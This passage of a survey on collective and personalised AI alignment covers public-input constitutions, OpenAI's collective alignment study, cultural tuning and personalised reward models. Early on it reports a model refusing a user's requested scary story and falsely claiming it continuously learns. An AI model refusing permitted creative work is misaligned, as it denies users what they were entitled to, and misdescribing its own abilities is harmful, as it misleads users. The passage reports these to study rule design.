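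Other answers show what can go wrong when a model applies rules literally. When a user requested a very scary story about death, the Standard model wrote one and the Public model refused. Huang and colleagues connect the refusal to the principle about being least scary, though voters probably did not intend it to rule out scary stories that users request. The Public constitution also favours responses that show "learning from mistakes and improvement". When a user asked whether it could learn new things, the Public model answered that it was continuously learning and got smarter with more data. The Standard model correctly answered that it did not learn from new experiences. The principle about learning had apparently led the Public model to break several other public principles about honesty.

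The researchers chose prompts that were likely to bring out differences, so these examples don't show how often such differences occur. They also had no direct measure of how well either model followed its constitution. There was only one model per constitution, so other random seeds might have produced somewhat different gaps. The experiment tests the effect of the principles, not of public participation. A company could have written the same sentence about disability without consulting anyone, although Anthropic hadn't written it.

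### OpenAI starts from examples

People can avoid some of these problems by judging specific responses before writing a general rule. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares this to law, where judges clarify a rule by applying it to one case after another. OpenAI took this approach to revise the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave. It had already made some changes after pilot studies with around 1,000 people, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025).

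OpenAI published a further study, *Collective alignment* (2025), in August of that year. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the US, each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts. All could read English, but they could write in their own language. For each prompt they ranked four responses and explained their ranking. OpenAI had generated three of the responses to express different opinions about how best to answer, and the fourth came from GPT-4o.

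OpenAI had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, which the participants didn't read. Its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time, and agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. The main disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

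The 80% figure is weaker evidence of public support for the Spec than it looks. OpenAI points out that the ranking model's earlier training had exposed it to data about human preferences, which may partly explain why it agrees with people. Having the same model rank the responses without the Spec would show how much the Spec contributes. An average of 80% could also mean that nearly everyone agrees with the Spec on most prompts, or that some people agree almost always and others much less often. OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared and left disagreements among them for later work.

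The company tried two ways of turning the differences into new rules. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes to the Spec, and kept those that brought the ranking model closer to the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. For one conversation, the researcher noticed that people would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But a researcher can't read every response once there are many more participants.

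OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, deferred others, and set some aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. It also warned that changes to rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy were less likely to succeed. It didn't show participants the final proposals, so it is unknown whether the participants would have recognised their views in them.

The company's main argument for reviewing the proposals was that participants had judged each prompt in isolation. Someone can reasonably approve of one piece of political writing without considering what happens if a campaign generates millions, each aimed at a different voter. Participants who accepted erotica didn't have to weigh it against children's safety or users' emotional dependence on a chatbot. These are good reasons not to adopt a majority's ranking automatically. But the review also meant that OpenAI's own judgement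 counted most on political and sexual content, where the public and the Spec differed most.

### Criteria for one prompt at a time

OpenAI has since used the same study to build *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of criteria that each apply to one prompt and so fall between a general rule and a single rating. For a question about whether universal basic income would help the US economy, for instance, participants wanted arguments on both sides, evidence from real trials, and no suggestion that poorer people are lazy.

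For each prompt, participants saw six ready-made criteria and rated them from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also add and rate their own. After removing unusable material, the researchers had 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

The full version of the dataset keeps conflicting criteria. For example, one user asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted no moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while others wanted an explanation of the Islamic context. A shorter version keeps up to four compatible criteria per prompt that have high average ratings. It omits both of these criteria for the Senegal prompt, and the researchers acknowledge that it often reflects dominant views.

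A response's score on the full version depends on which criteria it meets. Before rescaling, each criterion contributes

$$\bar{r} \times n^{1/4}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is its average rating and *n* is the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rate at 5 on average contributes 5 × 2 = 10. Participants never saw each other's additions, so if one person writes a criterion and rates it 10, it also contributes 10. This prevents widely rated criteria from drowning out everything else, but it lets one enthusiastic person count as much as 16 moderate ones.

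To test the scores, the researchers had 982 people (685 from the original study and 297 new) rank new responses to 140 of the prompts. The response with the higher score won a little over 60% of individual comparisons. When the researchers averaged everyone's rankings for each prompt, the scores matched the resulting order on about 75% of pairs. The criteria therefore predicted the group's overall view better than an individual's, as expected if people disagree. The short version did as well as the full one on both measures, so a few criteria per prompt may be enough to predict the average, though the missing criteria may still matter to the people who wanted them.

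### Talking before deciding

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI let participants discuss the issues with each other. Huang and colleagues suggest that discussion could produce more considered views. Two other projects have tried to get beyond people's first reactions.

Researchers at Google DeepMind developed STELA, in which facilitators lead group discussions about examples of a chatbot's responses. The researchers held discussions with four historically underrepresented groups in the US and drew up rules from what participants said. Participants can explain why a response bothers them, hear someone disagree, and change their minds. Facilitators can ask what people mean. If someone said an AI shouldn't be scary, for example, a facilitator could ask whether that included ghost stories. But the discussions take much more time per person than voting, and a small group can't show how common a view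 is in the population. A confident speaker or the facilitator may also sway the other participants.

The Meaning Alignment Institute, a non-profit, developed moral graph elicitation with funding from OpenAI. A chatbot interviews each participant about a difficult case, such as how to advise someone who is considering an abortion. It tries to identify the value behind the person's opinion, described as what they would pay attention to in that situation. Other participants then judge whether someone who moved from one value to another would have become wiser. Each judgement adds an arrow to a graph, and the values that people most often consider wiser receive the most support.

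This method records the situation in which a value applies, which a general constitution leaves out. It can also reveal agreement between people on opposite sides of a political issue, if both consider the same value wise. But the chatbot that interviews participants helps word their values, and people disagree about what counts as "wiser". A participant who thinks that obeying a religious rule is wiser than weighing each case can still be outvoted.

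### Who has the final say

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project told participants that they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab." The participants' part was small, since the model trained on their constitution was a research model, but they had some influence on Anthropic's products. When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in 2024, it added a principle about respecting disability rights, which it credited to this research.

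In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer constitution that explains the reasons for the behaviour it wants. The company uses the constitution to generate training data and rank responses, according to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026). In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) praises the document's seriousness but objects to how Anthropic wrote it, arguing that publishing rules doesn't give a company the authority to make them. He points out that the 79-page document never mentions the company's experiment with public input, and accuses Anthropic of ignoring its own evidence that such input is feasible and leads to different results.

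The disability principle in Claude 3 shows that Anthropic didn't ignore the experiment completely. Abiri also overstates the difference between the two constitutions when he recasts 50% agreement as 50% divergence. A concept that appears in only one constitution needn't conflict with anything in the other. The public's wish for creative responses, for example, is compatible with Anthropic's wish for responses suitable for children. But his central objection doesn't depend on these details. Nothing obliged Anthropic to adopt the public's principles, so it could accept one and leave out the rest.

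*Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes Anthropic's later discussions with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company hopes these discussions might inform Claude's constitution. The participants may well have thought harder about good character than a random sample of people would have, but they don't represent the public, and Anthropic still decides what to use.

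OpenAI also keeps the final decision. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes collective alignment as one of the ways the company gets public feedback. Any employee can propose changes to the Spec, and staff from different departments approve the final version. The Collective Intelligence Project has since run Global Dialogues, a series of international consultations about AI. These can reach people the American experiment left out, but the organisation doesn't control any major developer's model.

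As in PRISM, participation in both companies' studies was "thin", because people had little power over what happened to their views. Participants in the Anthropic experiment couldn't decide what the model was for or whether the company would use their rules. The researchers chose the seed statements, removed or merged most of the statements, and set the cut-off by counting ideas in the company's own constitution. Huang and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They add that their method doesn't cover decisions about how a company is run and could do harm by distracting people from those decisions.

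Huang and colleagues also defend the process by drawing on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that people who disagree about morality can still accept principles that come from a fair procedure. On Polis, every participant had the same opportunity to submit statements and vote. This is a reasonable argument for preferring the process to a decision by a few employees, but it is less convincing as a claim to democratic authority, because the participants had no mandate from other Americans, let alone from Claude's users abroad. Huang and colleagues are careful not to claim that the result represents the will of the American public.

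Another reply is that conventional preference learning involves just as many choices by researchers, most of them less visible, such as how OpenAI's staff settled hard cases for InstructGPT's labellers. By contrast, Huang and colleagues published the votes and the code they used to create the constitution, so anyone who thinks 0.723 is the wrong cut-off can try another and see which statements would have been included.

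A company also has reasons to keep a veto, since it is responsible for any harm its model does and may know about risks that participants never considered. It could still give participants more influence by deciding how it will select rules before it sees the votes, asking participants to approve the final wording, and publicly explaining why it rejected each proposal it turned down. OpenAI published its data and described proposals it had rejected, but it didn't ask participants to approve the final wording.

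## Adapting a model to a culture or social group

Developers who don't want to hold every user to one standard can start by adapting a model to what people in a particular country, religion or age group tend to prefer. They can describe the group in the prompt, tune a copy of the model on the group's data, or train a small extra module to predict the group's preferences from some of its survey answers.

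### A description in the prompt

The easiest method is to add a sentence such as "The user is from Brazil" to the prompt, which requires no training. What the model has already learned about Brazilians then shapes its answer.

The result depends on which trait the prompt mentions. *Whose Norms?* (2026) found that making a person in the prompt older often shifted models' reasoning from permissiveness to deference, with more language about respect. Country had the largest effect, followed by age and then gender. Naming a country in an English prompt can also give different results from writing the prompt in that country's language. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) tested eight models and found that English prompts naming a country gave results close to gender-neutral, while three of four local-language conditions leaned clearly male.

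Beck, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*, tested 17 models on seven datasets of texts that people had rated for toxicity, hate speech, stance or sentiment. One prompt asked how a white woman aged 25 to 34, with a master's degree and liberal politics, would rate a comment's toxicity. Such descriptions changed many predictions, in extreme cases more than 80% of them, but made them only slightly more accurate. For two datasets, the researchers had the raters' real profiles and could check predictions of each person's rating. These are the results for the two best models:

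| | Toxicity, no profile | Toxicity, with profile | Sentiment, no profile | Sentiment, with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (175B) | 43% | 44% | 34% | 37% |
| OPT-IML (30B) | 42% | 45% | 28% | 32% |

About 52% of the toxicity labels were "not toxic" and 41% of the sentiment labels were "neutral", so always giving those answers would probably have been more accurate.

The other five datasets had no usable profiles, so Beck and colleagues used profiles of the toxicity raters instead. InstructGPT's accuracy on one of these datasets still rose from 76% to 79%. Since the profiles didn't describe that dataset's actual raters, the gain likely came from taking a majority vote over predictions for five profiles, which evens out some errors.

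Paraphrasing the instruction while keeping the profile the same also changed 10% of InstructGPT's toxicity predictions, and leaving the instruction out changed 40%. A developer who tried only one wording could easily mistake its effect for an effect of age or gender.

These models are old, but newer ones have similar problems. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) compared simulated answers from Llama and Qwen models with real answers to 42 questions in the European Social Survey. With one version of the prompt, Qwen's predictions for 11 of the questions were negatively correlated with the answers of people within the same country.

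### A model tuned on one country's values

*PLURAL*, the dataset built on international values surveys, supports a method that takes more resources. It keeps 41 groups of survey questions about how people should behave or which goals are worth pursuing. A language model received the demographic details and answers of 100 respondents in each of 20 countries. The model then wrote requests for advice, each with a preferred response that fitted the respondent's answers and another that conflicted with them. In one example, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike over safety, and the preferred response advises against it.

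The method produced about 500,000 preference pairs without anyone comparing responses. The survey answers came from real people, but a language model predicted which chatbot responses they would prefer. The researchers checked 50 examples by hand and judged 98% faithful to the survey. They also noticed occasional mistakes, such as a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal.

They then used DPO to tune separate copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, with roughly 18,000 pairs each. To test the models, they used GLOBE, a study of middle managers that scores societies on nine dimensions, such as assertiveness and planning for the future. Each model answered 900 dilemmas, and GPT-5 Mini scored the answers on the same dimensions from 1 to 7.

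Tuning reduced the average gap between the model's scores and the target country's by between 15.7% (for Japan) and 27.7% (for India, where it fell from 1.30 points to 0.94). Naming the country in the prompt reduced the gap by only 1.4% to 6.3%, which could be due to chance. Even including the country's nine GLOBE scores in the prompt often didn't help. Tuning therefore worked better than prompting for a small model, though a larger model might make better use of the same information.

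The researchers also asked people in India, Brazil and Japan which of two responses was more typical of their country's values. They estimated that evaluators would choose the tuned model's response over the original's 66% of the time overall, 72% in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, where the preference was not statistically significant. Evaluators in India also preferred the model to one tuned on Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment data, 62% to 38%, even though the other model had three times as many training pairs. But the evaluators saw only the 36 prompts on which the models' automated scores differed most, so users would probably notice less difference in ordinary use.

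A response can also be typical of a country without being what the evaluator wants. One evaluator described Japanese society as valuing harmony, then added, "I personally place more importance on individual expression and human diversity." The study also asked evaluators about their own values, but *PLURAL* reports only the answers about the country.

The tuned models were much more alike than the countries were. Two countries' GLOBE profiles differed by 0.49 points on average, but two tuned models differed by 0.09, or 18% as much. Training the model to imitate the preferred responses, without using the rejected ones, raised this ratio to 30%. Part of the improvement may therefore come from a shift that all five models shared. Scoring the Indian model against Japan's profile would show how much of its gain was specific to India.

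Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in *From Surveys to Narratives*. Tuning models on World Values Survey data alone could make their cultural norms more uniform and interfere with their factual knowledge. Adding Wikipedia material and descriptions of everyday situations made the models more distinct. *PLURAL* also turns survey answers into situations, which may be why its Brazilian model did not score lower on a general knowledge test.

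### A module that learns from a few answers

Tuning a separate model for every group takes a lot of data and computation. *Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) instead trains one small module on many groups, so that it can adapt to a new group from a few examples.

In each training step, the module receives some of one group's survey results and predicts the rest. The training objective is

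$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{g,m}\left[\sum_{i=m+1}^{n} \log p_\theta\big(y_i^g \mid x_i,\, (x_1,y_1^g),\dots,(x_m,y_m^g)\big)\right]$$

Here $x_i$ is a numerical representation of a question together with one possible answer, and $y_i^g$ is the share of group *g* that chose it. The number of examples, *m*, varies at random during training, so the module learns to work with few or many. Developers can adapt the model to a new group by supplying examples from that group, without retraining.

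Zhao and colleagues tested the module on 22 US demographic groups and 14 countries, using 15 or 20 examples per group. They measured how closely the predicted distribution of answers matched the real one. The module scored 7.1% higher than the next-best method on the US groups and 8.4% higher on the countries. Putting the examples in the language model's prompt did worse than giving the model no information about the group.

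The US result is weaker than it looks because the groups overlap. A Hindu college graduate counts towards both the Hindu average and the graduate average, so when one group is new to the module, many of its members have already contributed to the training data through another. Countries don't overlap in this way. In both tests, each example summarises answers from many people, so the method reduces the number of questions a survey has to ask but still needs a decent sample of respondents.

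Developers could change what a chatbot writes by using the module in place of a reward model, for instance to pick the best of several responses. But the experiments covered only multiple-choice questions in English, and a group's answers about gun laws may be a poor guide to how its members want a chatbot to comfort them.

### Why a group average misjudges individuals

Even a perfectly accurate group profile may fit many of the group's members badly. The ecological fallacy is assuming that what holds for a group on average also holds for its individual members. Suppose 60% of people in country X and 40% in country Y want a religious reply to a question about grief, and everyone else wants a secular one. A model that follows the majority preference in each country would give 40% of people there the kind of reply they don't want.

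| Reply | Satisfied in X | Satisfied in Y | Satisfied overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious reply for everyone | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Each country's majority reply | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Random reply in each country's proportions | 52% | 52% | 52% |

Giving each country its majority reply satisfies 60% of people, 10 points more than giving everyone the same reply. But it gives an unsuitable reply to the other 40%, who are the secular people in X and the religious people in Y. The last row shows a model that reproduces the distribution of opinion, giving 60% religious replies in X and 40% in Y. Some people in each minority then get a suitable reply, but the model satisfies fewer people overall because it often gives people replies that suit the other group.

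Country accounts for only 4% of the variation in preferences in this example, even though the countries have opposite majorities. Real figures are often similar. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026) surveyed people in several countries about using language models for emotional support and found that country accounted for 4.2% to 6.1% of the variance in their views, after allowing for demographics. The rest of the variance includes differences between people with the same demographics, so it doesn't support the study's conclusion that demographics matter most. In the European Social Survey data, the median correlation between people's answers and a combination of their age, gender, education, income and politics was 0.21 within countries, which is also equivalent to about 4% of the variance. Across many text-rating tasks, *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024) found that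 personal characteristics explained less than 10% of the variance.

These figures are consistent with another result from *PLURAL*, in which a simple classifier correctly identified which of five countries people came from 89% of the time, using their answers to all the retained survey questions. Many answers that are each weakly related to country can together identify it, even if country is a poor guide to any single answer. A chatbot usually has to solve the harder problem of predicting one preference from the country.

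In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues tested whether group membership helps predict individuals' judgements of toxic comments. They used 111,780 ratings from 5,002 Americans. Their basic model had a separate final layer for each person, trained on that person's ratings. A second version added layers shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education level or sexual orientation. A third had the same extra layers, but with people assigned to groups at random.

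Using people's real groups brought no significant improvement over the basic model or over random groups. For women, for instance, the scores on a measure of accuracy out of 100 were 62.2 for the basic model, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with random ones. But the models already had about 22 ratings per person, so the experiment shows only that group membership added little to those ratings.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict how individual annotators would rate text on five kinds of judgement, such as politeness and offensiveness. The data covered 2,614 annotators in total. When the same annotators appeared in training and testing, adding their age, gender, race and education improved predictions, but adding an ID number for each person helped much more. For annotators whose ratings the model had never seen, the demographic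 details made almost no difference.

The researchers traced the earlier gains mostly to people with a combination of traits that nobody else in the test data had, so the description was enough to identify them individually. The description brought no consistent gain for people with common profiles. Some datasets, with as few as 86 people in training, were too small to reveal a weak demographic pattern, but the largest had more than 1,000 and gave the same result. All the annotators were in the US, so the experiment can't rule out larger differences between countries.

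### When a group label is worth using

The best case for group adaptation is a new user about whom the developer knows little else. Suppose people in the two-country example pick the kind of reply they prefer 80% of the time. The chance that a person wants religious replies then changes with each religious reply they choose:

| Religious replies chosen so far | Person in X | Person in Y |
|---|---|---|
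| None | 60% | 40% |
| One | 86% | 73% |
| Three in a row | 99% | 98% |

The country matters at first but is almost irrelevant after three choices, so a label is more useful as a starting guess than as a fixed setting. Information about values may make a better starting guess, since *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) found that short written descriptions of raters' values carried more usable information about their judgements than demographics did.

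Labels work better for local norms that nearly everyone shares. In the *PLURAL* study, the original model answered a prompt about planning a family reunion by suggesting a recurring date. The tuned model suggested a WhatsApp group, which an evaluator called "quintessentially Indian". If 95% of people in a country follow a custom, an answer that takes it into account will suit most users, and the few who don't follow it may still find it useful to know about.

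On questions of values, the same approach can easily become stereotyping. A user who mentions living in India may want advice on a quarrel with their parents, not the average Indian's view of family duty. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024) found that models prompted to answer as members of a demographic group gave less varied answers than real people did, for every group and type of question tested. For Black men and Black women, prompting with typical names tended to produce more realistic portrayals than prompting with explicit labels.

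A tuned model can serve minorities within a group worse even when developers use real data. In a *PLURAL* sample of 100 people, a religious minority that makes up 5% of the population would have about five members. Neither the GLOBE scores nor the question about typical values would show whether the model served them worse. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that data on individual respondents would let researchers check.

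A model that represents a group accurately may also repeat views that harm some of the group's members. If a survey respondent believed men have more right to a job than women, *PLURAL* contains responses arguing for that position. A woman in a country where most people hold that belief could reasonably object if a chatbot gave her worse career advice because of where she lives. *PLURAL*'s creators leave it to others to decide what to do with such responses. They suspect existing safety training is one reason tuning hardly changed the models' scores on gender equality.

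## Learning each person's preferences separately

A chatbot that learns from a user's own choices doesn't have to infer their preferences from their country or age. But each person makes few choices. PRISM participants made a median of 19 comparisons, too few to fit a reward model with billions of parameters. Developers therefore split the model in two. A large shared part learns from everyone's comparisons how responses can differ, for instance in length or tone. A small personal part, sometimes only two numbers, records how much one user cares about each difference.

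### Brevity and warmth

Suppose that only two features of a response matter, and that the shared part already scores both:

$$r_u(x,y) = w_{u,1} \times \text{brevity} + w_{u,2} \times \text{warmth}$$

Suppose too that each of a user's weights is either 2 or −2, which gives four types of user, and that these types are equally common. A new user makes three choices between replies that differ by one point on brevity, warmth or both. The table gives the probability of each type after each choice, calculated with the Bradley–Terry formula.

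| The user picks | Likes short, warm | Likes short, cool | Likes long, warm | Likes long, cool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Nothing yet) | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| A short, cool reply over a long, warm one | 25% | 49% | 1% | 25% |
| The shorter of two equally warm replies | 32% | 63% | under 1% | 4% |
| The warmer of two equally short replies | 78% | 21% | under 1% | 1% |

The first choice nearly rules out the possibility that the user likes long, warm replies. It reveals little about whether the user likes both brevity and warmth, or neither, because such a user would have found the two replies equally good. After two choices, the user seems to want short, cool replies, but the third choice overturns this.

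Some comparisons provide no information about a user's preferences. If two replies are equally short and equally warm, all four types choose at random. If one reply is plainly false, nearly everyone rejects it, so the choice doesn't distinguish this user from others. A thousand pairs that differ only in length would determine the brevity weight but not the warmth weight.

A poor set of candidate replies can make different preferences look the same. If a model's short replies are always curt, users must choose between brevity and warmth in every comparison, and their choices depend only on the difference between the two weights. A user with weights of 3 for brevity and 1 for warmth then makes the same choices as one with weights of 1 and −1, although the second user dislikes warmth. More comparisons of this kind wouldn't distinguish the two users, but adding a short, warm reply might.

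### A learned prefix for each user

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, build personalisation into the language model itself. Each user has an embedding, which the model processes as if it were a few extra words in front of the prompt. Training needs the usual comparisons plus an identifier for the person who made each one, and can also use a written description of that person.

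Their method, personalised DPO, starts from the score that standard DPO takes from the language model and makes it depend on the user *u*:

$$s_\pi(x,y,u) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x,u)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The loss has one part for known users and one for unknown users:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\alpha \log \sigma\big(s_\pi(x_i,y_{w,i},u_i) - s_\pi(x_i,y_{l,i},u_i)\big) + (1-\alpha)\log\sigma\big(s_\pi(x_i,y_{w,i},0) - s_\pi(x_i,y_{l,i},0)\big)\Big]$$

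Training uses every comparison twice, once with the embedding of the person who made it and once with a generic embedding, marked 0. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two. The method reduces to ordinary DPO when α is 0. If α were 1, nothing would train the generic embedding, and the model would have no sensible way to answer a new user.

A user's embedding can be the generic one plus a personal offset. But ten extra tokens in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model contain about 41,000 numbers, far too many to estimate from 19 comparisons. Li and colleagues therefore also tried building each embedding as a weighted mix of 10 or 100 shared ones, so that the model has to learn only 10 or 100 weights per person.

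One experiment by Li and colleagues shows both that the method can separate people and how it can go wrong. They took ten annotators of Reddit post summaries and replaced their choices with artificial ones, so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter. The tuned model wrote long summaries for the seven and nothing for the three. Li and colleagues count this as ideal behaviour, since an empty summary is the shortest possible, but a real person who picks shorter summaries presumably still wants a summary. The comparisons showed that these three users preferred shorter summaries but not how short they should be, and the model extrapolated to an empty one.

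On PRISM, the personalised models won 62–66% of comparisons with a standard DPO model, even though that model also received participants' written descriptions. This evidence is fairly weak. GPT-4o judged the comparisons by playing the role of each participant, and there were only 76 test cases from 20 people. Ties counted as wins for both sides, so two identical models would each have scored 100%. A version with learned embeddings but no written descriptions scored 51% on the same people, so with even a few ties it would have lost more often than it won. It scored 65% on a larger sample of 70 people. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had PRISM participants themselves judge models tuned this way and found only marginal gains over tuning on pooled preferences.

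### Inferring a hidden variable

An embedding tied to an identifier is no help for someone who joins after training. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, instead train a second network, the encoder, to read a few of a person's comparisons and estimate a hidden variable *z* that stands for their preferences. The reward model then scores responses using *z*:

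$$P(A \succ B \mid x,z) = \sigma\big(r(x,A,z) - r(x,B,z)\big)$$

In the two-feature example, *z* would play the part of the two weights, except that training decides what it represents. The encoder outputs a probability distribution over *z* rather than one value, so it can express uncertainty. The two networks train together on the objective

$$\max_{r,\,q}\; \mathbb{E}_{u}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z \mid D_u)}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w,z)-r(x,y_l,z)\big)\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid D_u)\,\|\,p(z)\big)\Big]$$

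where $D_u$ is a set of comparisons by user *u*, *q* is the encoder, and $p(z)$ is the distribution assumed before anyone has chosen anything. The first term rewards accurate predictions of the person's choices. The second penalises the encoder for moving away from the starting distribution, which discourages it from drawing firm conclusions from thin evidence.

Developers must know which comparisons came from the same person, but they don't need names or demographic details. The encoder can read a new user's comparisons without further training. The spread of *z* also indicates what to ask next. After two choices in the example, the user almost certainly likes brevity, so a question about warmth would be more useful than another about length.

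Poddar and colleagues report that their reward models were 10–25% more accurate than earlier methods, including a pooled reward model, on language tasks in which users' preferences conflicted. They also had to correct for scale, because one user's rewards can be much larger than another's, which distorts training when a single language model has to serve both.

The method can fail without any obvious sign. The penalty is smallest when the encoder gives everyone the same distribution, so if the reward model can predict most choices without *z*, it may learn to ignore *z*. This is called posterior collapse, and it leaves a pooled model with an unused input. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, observed this in simulated robotics tasks. They also point out that the encoder accepts only a fixed number of comparisons,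 so they had to train a new model for every number they wanted to test.

### A few weights on shared features

The two-feature example is a small case of a low-rank reward model:

$$r_u(x,y) = w_u \cdot \phi(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

The features $\phi$ are shared and learned from everybody's comparisons, and only the *K* weights in $w_u$ are specific to each user. LoRe and reward factorisation, two methods from 2025, take this form, as Kang (2026) notes in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*.

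"Low-rank" refers to how much the formula compresses. A table of 1,000 users' rewards for 10,000 responses has ten million entries. With two features, 22,000 numbers generate the whole table: two for each user and two for each response. To add a user, developers keep the features fixed and choose the weights that best explain the person's comparisons:

$$L_u(w) = -\sum_{i} \log\sigma\Big(w \cdot \big(\phi(x_i,y_{w,i}) - \phi(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)\Big)$$

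Weights can't express a preference for something that no feature measures. For example, if no feature measures whether a reply draws on religious faith, no choice of weights can express a wish for religious comfort. Learned features also have no labels like "warmth", so it may be hard to notice that one is missing.

Very small samples are also a problem. If someone has made only one choice and picked the shorter reply, the loss keeps falling however large their brevity weight grows. Developers can stop the fitting early or penalise large weights, but the fitted weight then depends heavily on its starting value.

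### Learning where to start

Meta Reward Modeling makes that starting point something to learn. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, keep the low-rank formula but train it to do well after a small amount of adaptation. An inner loop takes a user's few comparisons and moves the weights one step from a shared starting point $w_0$:

$$w_u = w_0 - a\,\nabla L_u(w_0)$$

where *a* is the step size. An outer loop then tests the adapted weights on other comparisons by the same person, and adjusts both $w_0$ and the features to reduce the error there. During training, the inner loop uses 10% of each person's data and the outer loop the other 90%.

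A surprising choice changes a user's weights much more than a predictable one. Suppose that the learned starting weights are 1 for brevity and 0 for warmth, and that the step size is 1. Under these weights, the probability that a user picks a long, warm reply over a short, cool one is 27%. If the user does pick it, their weights become 0.27 and 0.73, whereas the opposite choice would move them only to 1.27 and −0.27.

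The outer loop also gives more weight to people whose choices the adapted model still predicts badly. This should help users with unusual tastes, but someone may be hard to predict because they click carelessly, and then the extra weight goes to noise. In tests on PRISM, removing this weighting reduced accuracy for new users from 64.9% to 64.5%, while removing the meta-learning reduced it to 63.1%. Using more than two shared features brought no noticeable improvement.

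### When users differ enough

Sharing can work only if the training data reveal the right features. Suppose everyone in the data gives equal weight to brevity and warmth. Their choices depend only on the sum of the two scores, so a model can predict all of them with a single feature that mixes the two. A model with only that feature couldn't serve a newcomer who wants short but cool replies.

Kang formalises this idea as a condition called decision-relevant user diversity, which requires users' weights to together cover every direction in which an error in the features could change somebody's best response. The condition holds if the average of $w_u w_u^{\top}$ over users has full rank. With two features, full rank requires two users whose weights aren't multiples of each other, such as (2, 2) and (2, −2), but not (2, 2) and (1, 1).

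Kang measures success by regret, the total value users lose when the model recommends something other than their best response. If the condition holds, a simple method that always fits the data so far keeps total regret below a fixed limit, however long it runs. If the condition fails, Kang's theorem states that no method in a broad class can guarantee such a limit, and worst-case regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions. Going from a thousand interactions to a million only doubles the logarithm, so failing the condition wouldn't make personalisation impossible.

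The theorem relies on strong assumptions:

- Rewards follow the low-rank formula exactly, and choices follow the Bradley–Terry model or its version for several options.
- The number of users is finite, and the possible models form a bounded set that includes the true one.
- For every user and prompt, one response is best by at least a fixed margin.
- The learner always finds the model that fits the data best.

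The margin is the least realistic of these assumptions for a chatbot, since an open question usually has many answers of nearly equal quality. The theorem also covers a fixed set of users who all contribute data, so it doesn't directly apply to the newcomer above.

The claim that diversity is *necessary* is harder to accept than the claim that it helps. Kang's theorem about learning from a fixed dataset gives a comparably fast rate without listing diversity as a condition. The margin assumption alone also seems to rule out the bad case. If two candidate models give nearly identical scores to every response, and each user's best response leads by a clear margin, both models will recommend the same one. Kang's simulations don't settle whether diversity is necessary, because the online test used only one set of ten users, which met the diversity condition.

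### Training on anonymous choices

All of these designs require knowing which comparisons came from the same person. Kalra and colleagues drop this requirement for the training data. They subtract the representation of each rejected option from that of the chosen one, then apply principal component analysis to the differences to find the directions in which they vary most. They keep each direction and its opposite, since some people will want more of a feature and others less.

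A new user then makes a few comparisons, and each direction $v_j$ gets a weight according to how well it explains them:

$$k_j = \frac{e^{\ell_j}}{\sum_m e^{\ell_m}}, \qquad \ell_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma\Big(v_j \cdot \big(\phi(y_{w,i}) - \phi(y_{l,i})\big)\Big)$$

Suppose the directions are more brevity, less brevity, more warmth and less warmth. If a user picks a reply that is two points briefer and equally warm, the weights are 0.44, 0.06, 0.25 and 0.25. The warmth directions cancel out, which leaves a preference for brevity. The formula averages over comparisons, so it works with any number of them.

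This is consistent with the earlier finding that pooled data can't show whether a population is split or merely indecisive. The method collects possible directions of preference from the crowd and uses the new user's choices to select among them. It never determines who the annotators were or how many held each view.

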